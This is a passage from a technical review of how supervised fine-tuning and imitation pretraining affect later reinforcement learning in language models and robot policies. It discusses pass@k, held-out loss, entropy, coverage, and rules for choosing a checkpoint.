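If the scores were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 would mean that the checkpoint that scores higher after SFT also scores higher after RL in about 78% of pairs. At 0.95, this would rise to about 90%. So pass@1 is a usable guide, but the other two measures are considerably better.

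Held-out loss is a good predictor here because it reveals overfitting. As SFT repeats the data, pass@1 keeps improving while the loss on unseen solutions eventually starts to rise, and Kang and colleagues found that models with higher held-out loss gained less from RL. Among models trained on the same dataset, lower held-out loss went with better results after RL, which is the opposite of the anti-correlation claim. The SFT score was misleading, and training loss presumably would have been too.

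Held-out loss can't rank models that learned from different datasets. A model trained on short solutions may have a high loss on long ones only because it writes in a different style, so no single held-out set is fair to all of them. Pass@64 doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on whether the answers are correct. But it takes a lot of compute, since it requires at least 64 samples per problem and reasoning models write long answers.

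Although the study is very large, each correlation uses few SFT models (16 in the first row and 10 in the second). The predictions of actual scores are also less certain than the rankings. Aphale and Liu cite an $R^2$ of 0.94, which Kang and colleagues got for the Llama models by averaging the predictions from held-out loss and pass@64. For the Mistral models, the same average reached only 0.72, with a standard error of 0.24.

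### A series of checkpoints whose order reverses

A better score after SFT did not reliably predict a better result after RL in that study, and Aphale and Liu report a case where it predicted a worse one. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with written reasoning, saved five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, and ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each. They did this with three random seeds.

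The table gives averages over the seeds. The "best during RL" column comes from tests run every 50 steps with 20 samples per problem. The last column comes from a larger evaluation with 128 samples per problem.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | pass@1 before RL | pass@10 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
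| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 before RL had the lowest peak during RL, and this happened with every seed. Across the 15 runs, the rank correlation with the best pass@10 during RL was −0.75 for pass@1 before RL and +0.69 for entropy before RL. Entropy after ten steps of GRPO did better still, at +0.82. (These figures remove average differences between seeds.)

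The larger evaluation shows the same result, but more weakly. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint still ranks last, but the best starting point is now the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, and RL lowered pass@10 for every checkpoint. The two evaluations are also not very consistent with each other. The larger one scores the 5.8-epoch checkpoint at 0.553, higher than the best score seen during training.

The fifteen runs also provide less evidence about entropy than the correlations suggest, because they cover only five lengths of SFT. The average peak fell with each increase in SFT length, from 1.0 to 5.8 epochs, so anything that changes steadily during SFT would correlate with it. The number of epochs predicts the order of the five averages perfectly, while entropy has a rank correlation of only 0.7 with them. The experiment shows that long SFT hurt this model's RL results, but not that low entropy was the reason.

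### The threshold for a useful learning signal

Aphale and Liu explain the reversal by the loss of mixed groups, the groups of samples containing both successes and failures that GRPO needs. For a group of size $g$, they define a threshold $p^*(g)$ as the success rate below one half at which exactly half of all groups give no signal:

$$(1-p^*)^g + (p^*)^g = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The left-hand side falls steadily as the success rate rises from 0 to one half, so for $g \geq 3$ there is exactly one solution in this range. This threshold is 0.159 for groups of four, 0.083 for eight, 0.042 for sixteen and 0.021 for thirty-two. For large groups it is close to $0.69/g$, so doubling the group size roughly halves it.

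Their runs used groups of eight. In one run, the 5.8-epoch checkpoint began RL with a pass@1 of 0.187, well above 0.083. Its pass@1 fell to 0.085 by step 50 and to 0.020 by step 200. At a pass@1 of 0.020, the formula implies that 85% of groups give no signal.

This can explain why the model had trouble recovering, but not why it got worse. Most of the fall in pass@1 happened above the threshold, and a group without a signal leaves the policy unchanged. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) did further damage, but they don't test this. The model still improved somewhat, with its pass@10 rising from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400.

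Nor can the threshold pick a starting point. The 1.0-epoch checkpoint started closest to 0.083 and had the best peak.

The calculation also treats every problem as equally difficult, which makes the signal look stronger than it is. With a success rate of 0.187 on every problem, 19% of groups of eight would give no signal. But the checkpoint's pass@10 was 0.70, so ten samples all fail 30% of the time on average, and eight samples must all fail at least that often. (Both figures come from test problems. The researchers chose the RL problems separately, leaving out those that a checkpoint from the middle of SFT always failed or nearly always solved.)

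A second series, from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started far above the threshold, with pass@1 between 0.351 and 0.413. RL improved every checkpoint slightly and left their ranking by pass@10 unchanged. Pass@10 after RL was between 0.841 and 0.884 at all four depths tested. Entropy before RL fell by more than half across these checkpoints, from 0.399 to 0.185, without obvious harm. This fits the idea that a high success rate protects a model from the effects of long SFT. But DeepSeek-Coder is also larger than the Qwen model and from a different family, and either difference could be responsible.

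### Can entropy warn of a bad starting point?

Aphale and Liu propose a check that takes almost no compute. Before RL, they run the model once on each of 40 prompts and measure the entropy of the next token at the point where the answer begins. They flag a checkpoint as risky if the average is below 0.18 nats, which is the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 95.6% and 4.4%.

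The cutoff comes from one seed of the Qwen series, and even within that series it doesn't separate good starting points from bad ones. It flags the checkpoints at 1.9, 2.9 and 5.8 epochs. However, the 1.9-epoch checkpoint was the best starting point in the larger evaluation, and the unflagged 3.8-epoch checkpoint had the second-lowest peak. The researchers present the cutoff as specific to this model and claim only that lower entropy signals higher risk.

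A second check is whether entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150 of RL. It flagged the 2.9- and 5.8-epoch checkpoints. Stopping a 400-step run at step 150 saves 62.5% of the computation.

Low entropy is probably not the whole problem, because an attempt to raise it made RL results worse. The researchers trained the 5.8-epoch checkpoint with label smoothing, which replaces the usual training target with one that gives the recorded token 90% of the probability and spreads the other 10% evenly over the whole vocabulary. Pass@1 before RL rose from 0.187 to 0.600, the highest in the study, but the best pass@10 during RL was 0.214, the lowest in the study and less than half the figure without smoothing.

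They argue that smoothing gives extra probability to arbitrary tokens rather than to plausible alternative solutions, so RL has more variety to explore but little of it is useful. This is a reasonable warning against treating entropy as a goal, but it doesn't explain the whole result. It implies that smoothing should make right answers less likely, yet pass@1 more than tripled. And at a success rate of 0.600, about 98% of groups of eight would contain both right and wrong answers, so a lack of signal can't have started the collapse.

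A penalty for moving away from the starting model during RL didn't help either. It lowered the best pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461 for the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, and from 0.824 to 0.684 for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint. The experiments covered only one penalty strength and one smoothing strength, each with a single seed.

The evidence for the reversal itself is also narrow. It comes from one three-billion-parameter model, one kind of task with a right-or-wrong reward, and a test set of 40 problems, so each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points. Reversals also occur outside programming, however. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reasoning models with stronger SFT results can perform much worse after identical RL than models with weaker SFT results. It attributes this to a mismatch between the SFT data, which another model or a person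 wrote, and the answers the model generates during RL.

### Long SFT can harm RL in other ways

A model can also respond poorly to RL even when its gradients are large. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter model after 2 and 32 epochs of SFT on mathematics. The extra 30 epochs cut training loss from 0.111 to 0.002 per token and entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. Pass@1 on MATH-500 barely changed, from 15.2% to 15.8%, while the gap between pass@1 and pass@k shrank from 15.3 to 11.2 points. RL then improved the 32-epoch model much less than the 2-epoch model, both on mathematics similar to the training data and on other tasks.

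A training loss of 0.002 means the model has almost memorised the data. It gives a typical 500-token training solution a probability of about 37%, compared with roughly $10^{-24}$ at a loss of 0.111. The study doesn't compare held-out losses, but the loss on new solutions very likely rose.

During RL, the 32-epoch model had much larger gradients than the 2-epoch one, yet its weights moved less. Losing mixed groups would make gradients smaller, so that can't be the main problem here. Liu and colleagues call the problem a loss of plasticity, meaning RL can no longer reshape the model effectively. They link it to overconfident predictions and to sharpness, a property of the weights that may also explain why some pretrained models finetune badly.

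Their remedy works on the finished checkpoint. They average its weights with those of the model before SFT, often in equal parts:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

They then find the neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions and reset those neurons to their original values. RL worked again after this, and the repaired model did better than the 2-epoch one on tasks unlike the training data, so the damage is at least partly reversible. But averaging reduces both overconfidence and sharpness, so we can't tell from its success which of the two was hurting RL.

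RL can also fail for a more technical reason. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) ran RL on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. Training collapsed from the 1-epoch and 16-epoch checkpoints, even though the 16-epoch one had a higher pass@1 than the 8-epoch one. RL systems usually use different software to generate answers and to compute updates, and the two programs give slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This gap was about five times larger for the 16-epoch model. That model also became more likely to produce tokens to which it gave extremely low probabilities, which makes updates unstable. The collapse from the 1-epoch checkpoint shows that stopping SFT very early can be just as bad.

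### What SFT forgets and RL restores

The tests so far have mostly resembled the training tasks. Jin and colleagues tested models under changed rules. In their main task, the model receives four playing cards and must combine their numbers into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during SFT, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test.

An 11-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy under the new rules peaked at SFT checkpoint 140 and then declined, although held-out loss under the old rules kept falling. Learning the answer format can't explain the peak, because the model had mastered the format by checkpoint 50. The researchers then ran RL from many SFT checkpoints, using PPO, which estimates advantages with a learned value function instead of a group average.

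RL recovered some of the lost ability, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and it generally didn't beat the early peak. In that range, the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the old rules. The researchers argue that PPO needs a reasonable balance of successes and failures, which is missing when the model is too weak or too specialised. The usual claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises therefore depends on which SFT checkpoint serves as the baseline. RL improves generalisation over the last checkpoint, but mostly by restoring what the model had learned by the best one and then lost.

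A similar pattern appeared with broader training data, when two Qwen2.5 models were trained on a public collection of reasoning examples and then with RL on mathematics. The results are average scores across six benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint on these benchmarks | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

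RL recovered about 85% of the lost performance for the larger model and 36% for the smaller one. On mathematics itself, RL barely changed average pass@k, which went from 62.5 to 62.9 for the larger model and from 51.0 to 50.8 for the smaller one.

The held-out loss in the card game did not reveal the problem because it measured how well the model had learned the old rules, not the new ones. A pretraining loss averaged over text unrelated to the RL task has the same weakness.

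Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into directions (singular vectors) and their strengths (singular values) to see what changes inside the model. Restoring the earlier strengths made almost no difference. Restoring some of the directions recovered part of the Llama model's lost ability, so the forgetting seems to come from directions that rotate during SFT. An early version of SFT that protects the main directions kept more of the out-of-distribution accuracy.

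RL doesn't always repair this kind of forgetting. In *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026), an image-and-text model went through SFT on a specialised task before RL. Even a tenth of an epoch of SFT reduced its general abilities, and RL on the specialised task didn't restore them. After a full epoch on image captions, its score on MMMU, a broad test of questions about images, was 45.2% instead of 51.2%.

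### Deciding when to stop SFT

Held-out loss alone can sometimes show that a checkpoint has trained for too long. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to solve wireless engineering problems. During SFT, training loss fell from about 0.75 to 0.36. Held-out loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684, then rose to about 0.71, an increase of less than 4% that would be easy to dismiss. RL from the final checkpoint gave noticeably worse accuracy than RL from an earlier one, so the researchers used an intermediate checkpoint for their main experiments.

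Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, report that a model can drift too far from its original distribution during SFT before ordinary overfitting begins. They recommend stopping SFT when the model's answers are most diverse, as measured by entropy and by self-BLEU, the overlap in wording between a model's answers to the same prompt (less overlap means more diversity). On mathematics, the checkpoints with peak diversity consistently gave better results after RL than those with the best SFT scores.

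This is compatible with the failure of label smoothing. An SFT checkpoint may have high entropy because it still assigns probability to several sensible ways to solve a problem. Label smoothing also raises entropy, but it does so by adding probability to tokens unrelated to the solution. Entropy can therefore help to choose between checkpoints of an ordinary SFT run, even if increasing it directly is a poor way to improve them.

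A single stopping point also treats all the data alike, though a model may have learned some tokens thoroughly while it is still learning others. Li and colleagues therefore propose the Adaptive Early-Stop Loss (AESL), which in effect stops training at different times for different parts of the data. Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Why the Best SFT Checkpoint May Hurt RL Performance*, a summary of the paper, describes two adjustments to the usual cross-entropy loss:

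- For each token, AESL reduces the weight of the loss when the model already gives that token a high probability.
- For each position in a solution, it looks at the model's average confidence in the text so far. If this is high, the loss on later tokens is relaxed, which leaves the model freer to continue in its own way.

The token-level adjustment resembles Direct Coverage Optimization, but it works on single tokens instead of whole answers or steps of a proof.

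After RL, models prepared with AESL consistently scored higher on mathematics benchmarks than models prepared with ordinary SFT or the other methods tested. The experiments covered only mathematics and three models with seven or eight billion parameters, two from Qwen2.5 and one from Llama.

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) shifts weight in the other direction, toward tokens that the model already finds likely, by multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model gives it. *PriFT* (2026) ran the same RL after ordinary SFT and after DFT, on models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The DFT checkpoint was better before RL but gained less from it, especially on pass@16. One would expect this if extra confidence improves the SFT score but makes the model's answers less varied.

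Some problems are easier to find by reading the model's output. *HaPRL* (2026) trained an agent that answers questions about an image by repeatedly zooming in on parts of it. SFT checkpoints with lower loss often kept cropping the same area or got stuck in loops while trying to recover from a mistake. The researchers therefore ran each checkpoint on 20 held-out prompts and chose one to start RL from based on how often it gave an answer, how often it selected valid image regions, and how long its responses were.

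## Does action-prediction loss mislead in robot learning?

Action-prediction loss can mislead, because a robot policy's loss on held-out demonstrations may rise during training while the robot gets better at the task. The average error of the actions the policy generates predicts the robot's performance better. However, that error tends to be lower at late checkpoints, which in several simulated tasks were worse starting points for RL than earlier ones. These simulated experiments are the most direct evidence that a better prediction score can go with worse results after RL. Their policies trained for hundreds of passes over a few hundred demonstrations, so the finding may not carry over to large-scale language pretraining.

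### How robot policies differ from language models

A robot's actions are continuous, and two that are a millimetre apart may work equally well. There is usually no single right action whose probability one could measure. Many policies generate a short sequence of future actions, called an "action chunk", all at once. Some use diffusion, and others use flow matching, a closely related method in which the network learns the direction from random noise to the demonstrated actions.

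Demonstrations are also scarce because a person has to steer the robot through each one, so policies are trained on the same ones many times. Sun and colleagues trained their single-task policies for 800 passes over the demonstrations.

Errors also affect the policy's later inputs. If a robot reaches too far, its cameras show a scene that may not appear in any demonstration, which makes its next action more likely to be wrong. Suppose a task takes 40 action chunks and each has a 1% chance of causing a mistake the robot can't recover from. The robot then succeeds 67% of the time. At 2% per chunk, it succeeds only 45% of the time. Because occasional bad actions lower the success rate this much, a policy that sticks to a few reliable actions can outperform one that reproduces all of the demonstrators' variety.

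### When held-out loss rises but the robot improves

Robotics researchers have known for years that held-out loss is a poor way to choose a checkpoint. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested every checkpoint of their simulated policies. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, or the last one, lowered the success rate by 10% to 100% relative to the best checkpoint.

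The problem persists with more data. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained large policies on 7,000 hours of demonstrations and tested them on real robots. Held-out loss had no significant correlation with success. Lower training loss and lower held-out action error both correlated with higher success, with action error showing the strongest correlation. In one run, held-out loss fell and then rose while the robot kept improving.

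Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found an even larger divergence in policies trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task. For the diffusion and flow-matching policies whose training runs Cowling tracked, held-out loss rose to 2 to 5.3 times its value at the first saved checkpoint, while the error of the generated actions stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. Stopping each run at its lowest held-out loss would have ended it after 10% of the planned training.

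The two measures can diverge because denoising loss scores every step of the denoising process, while action error scores only the result. Recall that training mixes a demonstrated action $a_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ to make $a_t = \alpha_t a_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$. If the network's guess at the noise implies a clean action $\hat a_0$, its squared error is

$$\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon\|^2 = \frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\|\hat a_0 - a_0\|^2 .$$

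With little noise, say $\sigma_t^2 = 0.01$ and $\alpha_t^2 = 0.99$, the multiplier is 99. With a lot of noise, say $\sigma_t^2 = 0.99$ and $\alpha_t^2 = 0.01$, it is about 0.01. The same error in the action therefore adds nearly 10,000 times as much to the loss when the noise is low as when it is high.

After many passes over the same data, the network learns to pull noisy actions towards actions in the training data. Suppose the training demonstrations turn the wrist by 30° and 34° in similar situations, and a held-out demonstration turns it by 32°. The network may pull a slightly noisy version of 32° to 34°, which makes the loss large, but the robot might still grasp the object at 34°.

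Action error can also mislead, especially when it is used to compare different kinds of policy. In Cowling's study, the kind with the lowest held-out action error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, because the arm usually never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, since the demonstrator always moved. In trials where the arm did move, action error predicted success well, though Cowling tested this for only one kind of policy.

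Overfitting may help a cloned policy. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies on 10,000 or 30,000 simulated demonstrations, and the policies succeeded much less often at the point of lowest held-out loss than at the end of training. Park and Levine suggest that an overfitted policy closely follows the most similar demonstration, which keeps the robot in situations the demonstrations cover, but they have only indirect evidence for this.

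All of these results are about using a cloned policy directly. If RL comes next, it can be a mistake to train for as long as action error keeps falling, even though these results might suggest doing so.

### Average success rises while some starting positions become unsolvable

Sun and colleagues tracked pass@k throughout robot pretraining in two settings. In the first, they trained a separate diffusion policy on each of five tasks from MimicGen, a simulated benchmark, with 200 demonstrations per task, and measured pass@k on 500 starting conditions per task. In the second, they trained $\pi_{0.5}$, a large model that takes images and language instructions, on 65 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, with 100 demonstrations per task.

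In both settings, pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger $k$. Pass@1 often kept improving after pass@10 had begun to fall. In one run on the 3-Piece Assembly task, pass@1 rose from 0.299 to 0.328 between epochs 400 and 800, while pass@10 fell from 0.639 to 0.591.

On the Threading task, the researchers counted the successes in 32 attempts from each start. Late in training, more starts had many successes, but more also had none. The policy became more reliable where it already did well and lost its occasional successes elsewhere.

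Pass@1 can miss this, as in the earlier example with models A and B. Suppose half the starts are easy and half are hard.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easy starts | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Success rate, hard starts | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| pass@1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| pass@10 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

For a start with success rate $q$, a small change in $q$ changes pass@k by $k(1-q)^{k-1}$ times as much. At $k=10$, this factor is 1.3 for the hard starts at the earlier checkpoint and 0.0002 for the easy ones. Pass@10 therefore depends almost entirely on the hard starts.

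### What happens after finetuning

To find out whether this loss matters later, Sun and colleagues compared the final checkpoint of each pretraining run with an earlier one, which they selected using a rule described below. The two had similar pass@1, but the earlier one had higher pass@k at large $k$.

The researchers first tried two simpler methods that use data from the policy's own attempts. In filtered cloning, they ran each checkpoint the same number of times, added its successful attempts to the original demonstrations and trained a new policy on the combined data. In critic ranking, they trained a value function, or critic, for each checkpoint on its attempts, including the failures. Both critics scored the same eight candidate action chunks in new situations. The researchers ran 16 simulated continuations from each candidate and compared the critics' rankings with the share that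 succeeded.

| Test | Task | Selected checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning, pass@1 | Threading | 0.371 | 0.321 |
| Filtered cloning, pass@32 | Threading | 0.886 | 0.812 |
| Filtered cloning, pass@1 | Mug Cleanup | 0.558 | 0.502 |
| Filtered cloning, pass@32 | Mug Cleanup | 0.914 | 0.866 |
| Share of pairs the critic ranks correctly | Threading | 0.534 | 0.521 |
| Share of pairs the critic ranks correctly | Mug Cleanup | 0.589 | 0.547 |

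The selected checkpoint did better in every row. The example above shows why it did better in filtered cloning. 22% of the earlier checkpoint's successes come from hard starts, compared with 2% of the later one's, so the later checkpoint adds almost no new data where the policy most needs it. The critic results are weaker evidence because neither critic ranked pairs on Threading much more accurately than the 50% expected by chance.

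The main RL test used DICE-RL, a method from Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*. It leaves the pretrained policy $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ unchanged and trains a small network $r_\theta$ to correct its actions:

$$a = \pi_{\text{pre}}(s,z) + r_\theta(s,z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $z$ is the random noise from which the policy generates an action. This approach is called residual RL. A penalty on the size of the correction normally keeps the robot close to its pretrained behaviour, but the method relaxes the penalty where the critic finds a better action. When collecting data, the robot also uses the critic to choose among several corrected actions, a method called Best-of-N. How well finetuning works therefore depends heavily on the actions the pretrained policy generates.

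Residual RL reached higher success rates from the selected checkpoint than from the final one on all five MimicGen tasks, with the same number of interactions. The same was true when the researchers repeated pretraining with 500 demonstrations per task.

The selected checkpoint did better on four of the five tasks even with OGPO, which updates the full action generator and so might make the choice of checkpoint matter less. These experiments used flow-matching policies that received the simulator's state instead of images. On RoboCasa, both checkpoints were finetuned on target tasks with SFT instead of RL, using identical data and settings. The selected checkpoint again had higher pass@1 and pass@32 throughout finetuning.

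However, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k at large $k$ can't rank all checkpoints. They also ran residual RL on three tasks from much earlier checkpoints, which had more coverage but lower pass@1. On some tasks, such a checkpoint overtook the selected one if RL ran for long enough. With less RL, its poor starting performance could leave it behind the selected one. Pass@k at large $k$ is therefore most useful for choosing between checkpoints with similar pass@1.

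### Good actions must be present, and failures must be concentrated

Sun and Song studied what makes a pretrained policy easy to improve with DICE-RL. They concluded that the policy's bad actions matter as well as its good ones, which suggests why coverage isn't enough.

Their first measure is the share of the policy's actions that are nearly as good as the demonstrator's. For a situation $s$ from the demonstrations, let $\hat G(s)$ be an estimate of the return from that point (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less), and let $Q$ be the critic's estimate for an action. With a threshold $\alpha$,

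$$\text{GoodCov} = \Pr_{s,z}\left[\,Q\big(s,\pi_{\text{pre}}(s,z)\big) \geq \alpha\,\hat G(s)\right].$$

The other measure, BadEnt, is the entropy of the actions that fall below this threshold. The researchers divide the range of each action coordinate into 50 bins, compute the entropy of the bad actions across the bins, and average over coordinates and situations. The entropy for a coordinate ranges from 0, when all the bad actions fall in one bin, to about 3.9 nats, when they spread evenly over all 50.

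Low BadEnt means the policy keeps making the same mistakes. A robot that always reaches a centimetre too far left needs only one correction, and every failed attempt provides more evidence for it. If another robot sometimes reaches too far left, sometimes grips too early and sometimes turns the wrong way, RL has to learn several corrections from the same number of attempts.

The researchers tested this idea with two sets of human demonstrations collected by Mandlekar and colleagues. One set comes from a single experienced operator, and the other comes from six people, of whom two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. On Transport, a task in which two robot arms pass a hammer between them, the policy trained on the six-person set had higher GoodCov and a higher success rate than the single-operator policy before RL, but performed worse after RL.

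Its BadEnt was also much higher. People with different habits and skill levels are likely to show more good ways to do a task, but also more bad ones. A policy that imitates all of them can produce a good action more often and still fail less predictably. Sun and Song think this unpredictability made RL less consistent and less efficient.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. It comes from comparing two datasets that differ in more than the spread of failures, and both measures depend on the critic's estimates being accurate. The penalty on large corrections may also make DICE-RL unusually sensitive to scattered failures.

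Comparing checkpoints from the same run supports the general idea. As pretraining continued, GoodCov fell, but the policy's bad actions also became less varied. RL worked best from intermediate checkpoints, which still had many good actions and had already lost some of their scattered bad ones. This could explain why a very early checkpoint can be a poor starting point despite high pass@k. Wagenmaker and colleagues also note that covering the demonstrator's actions, though sometimes necessary, doesn't guarantee efficient RL.

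### Why late training loses coverage

Sun and colleagues trace the loss of coverage to overfitting. The table shows how the different measures changed late in their MimicGen runs.

| Measure | Change late in training |
|---|---|
| Training denoising loss | Falls at every noise level |
| Held-out denoising loss, high noise | Falls |
| Held-out denoising loss, low noise | Rises |
| Held-out action error, average over samples | Generally keeps falling or levels off |
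| Held-out action error, best of many samples | Rises |
| pass@1 | Generally keeps rising or levels off |
| pass@k at large $k$ | Falls |

Whether lower loss goes with worse RL performance therefore depends on which loss is measured. Lower training loss does, and so generally does lower average held-out action error. Held-out denoising loss at low noise correctly indicates a problem, but it may reach its minimum much too early for that to be a good stopping point, as in Cowling's runs.

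To test directly for overfitting, the researchers trained two policies on separate sets of 200 Threading demonstrations and kept another 600 for testing. They then gave both policies the same held-out observations and the same starting noise. If both were learning what the task requires, their actions should become more alike. Their actions did converge at first, but they diverged later in training.

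The researchers also measured the distance from each policy's actions to the nearest action in its own training set, and divided it by the same distance for held-out demonstrations. A ratio below 1 means the policy's actions are closer to its training data than the held-out demonstrations are. The ratio fell for both policies as training continued, so each was fitting its own 200 demonstrations more closely.

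A simple calculation suggests why the damage appears at low noise. At noise level $r = \sigma_t/\alpha_t$, the training examples that could plausibly explain a noisy action $a$ are those with similar observations and with actions within a distance of roughly $r$. With $n$ training examples, their expected number is proportional to

$$n \; p(o)\; p(a \mid o)\; r^{d},$$

where $p(o)$ is the density of training examples around the observation $o$, $p(a \mid o)$ is the density of demonstrated actions near $a$ for that observation, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which actions vary. If $d$ is 5, halving the noise leaves only one thirty-second as many examples. The network then has very few examples to generalise from and may simply memorise them. The calculation doesn't prove that a network will do this, but the experiments fit it: held-out loss rose most for observations with few similar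 training examples.

The researchers also linked low noise to the change in behaviour. Their policy removes noise in ten steps. They replaced the epoch 800 network with the epoch 200 network for two steps at a time. Using the epoch 200 network for the last two steps, where noise is lowest, recovered most of its advantage in pass@10 and reduced pass@1. Using it for any other pair had little effect.

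Several other explanations don't fit the results. Pass@10 still fell late in training with networks from 24 million to 1 billion parameters, with the image encoder frozen, and with no image encoder. It also fell with a constant learning rate, whereas Yano and colleagues found that removing learning-rate decay improved language models' scores after SFT. Lowering the constant learning rate delayed the fall in pass@10 but also delayed the rise in pass@1.

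Coverage usually fell less, and sometimes began to fall later, with 500 demonstrations per task instead of 200. More pretraining data also led to better finetuning in other studies. Sun and Song got better RL results on Transport as they increased pretraining demonstrations from 50 to 150. Allshire and colleagues' policies did better after finetuning on four difficult tasks when they were pretrained on 7,000 hours of demonstrations instead of 3,500. These results suggest that the harm comes from repeating a limited dataset rather than from pretraining itself.

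This is compatible with Park and Levine's finding that overfitting can help a cloned policy. A policy that closely follows one familiar demonstration may succeed more often on its first try but lose the alternatives that RL could have reinforced. This is only a possible explanation, since Park and Levine didn't test RL.

### Choosing a checkpoint without running the robot

Pass@k is practical to measure in simulation, but on a real robot someone would have to restore the same starting position before every attempt. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that needs only held-out demonstrations.

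One option is to sample many actions for each held-out observation and record the error of the one closest to the demonstrator's. This measures coverage, but it favours checkpoints that are too early. An early policy may produce one excellent action and many terrible ones, and only the excellent one affects the result, even though a robot has to choose acceptable actions throughout the task.

Their rule uses the whole range of errors instead. For each checkpoint $\tau$, it works as follows:

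1. Sample many actions at each held-out observation and compute their squared distances from the demonstrated action.
2. Find the quantiles of these errors at each observation, such as the 5th or 95th percentile, and average each quantile over observations to get $\bar Q_\tau(u)$.
3. Rescale the logarithm of each quantile so that the best checkpoint scores 0 and the worst scores 1:

$$r_\tau(u) = \frac{\log \bar Q_\tau(u) - \min_{s} \log \bar Q_{s}(u)}{\max_{s} \log \bar Q_{s}(u) - \min_{s} \log \bar Q_{s}(u)} .$$

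4. Average the scores for quantiles below the median to get a coverage score, $r_{\text{cov}}$, and those above it to get a reliability score, $r_{\text{rel}}$.
5. Choose the checkpoint with the smallest value of $\max\{r_{\text{cov}}, r_{\text{rel}}\}$.

The low quantiles show whether the policy can still produce actions close to the demonstrator's, and the high quantiles show how bad its worse actions are. Suppose an early checkpoint scores 0.1 for coverage and 0.7 for reliability, a middle one scores 0.3 and 0.25, and a late one scores 0.9 and 0.05. The larger score for each is 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively, so the rule picks the middle checkpoint because 0.3 is the lowest.

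On Threading, the rule selected epoch 350, the same checkpoint that a similar balancing rule selects when applied to the full pass@k results. On the other tasks, it selected checkpoints close to the ones based on pass@k. When the researchers doubled the Threading run to 1,600 epochs, the rule still selected an intermediate checkpoint.

They also tested the rule on a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block into position. They trained for 200 epochs on 680 demonstrations, and the rule selected the checkpoint from epoch 46. That checkpoint beat the final one by 10% on pass@1 and 20% on pass@5, with five attempts from each of 20 starting positions. This is encouraging, but the pass@5 difference is only a few starting positions, and the experiment didn't include RL on the robot.

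Like other measures based on held-out demonstrations, the rule can't detect a failure that never appears in them, such as the motionless arm in Cowling's study. Catching that failure would still require a few trials on the robot.

### Generating more training data

Selecting an earlier checkpoint gives up any later improvement. Sun and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss of coverage by giving the policy new examples throughout training.

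The JointAug method trains a second generative model on the same demonstrations to produce observations and matching action chunks together. The policy then trains on batches drawn half from the real demonstrations and half from this generator. JointAug learns which actions and observations belong together, whereas adding noise only to the actions could leave them unsuited to the observations.

The generator can also overfit, so the researchers compare its actions with training and held-out demonstrations. They find the first saved checkpoint whose actions are closer to the training demonstrations than to the held-out ones. They then generate data from this checkpoint and four later ones, spaced 100 epochs apart. Using just one checkpoint from this period worked nearly as well.

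On the five MimicGen tasks, JointAug prevented the late drop in pass@10 and matched or improved pass@1. Posterior behavioural cloning also kept pass@10 higher than ordinary training did, but it lowered pass@1 on some tasks. After residual RL, the final JointAug checkpoint greatly outperformed the final ordinary checkpoint and often matched or beat the checkpoint selected with the rule.

The largest difference came on a harder version of 3-Piece Assembly, with 500 demonstrations. JointAug raised pass@10 from below 0.1 to about 0.8. RL from the JointAug checkpoint reached a success rate above 0.8, while RL from the ordinary checkpoint stayed near zero. JointAug also raised pass@1 substantially, so better coverage may not be the only reason RL succeeded.

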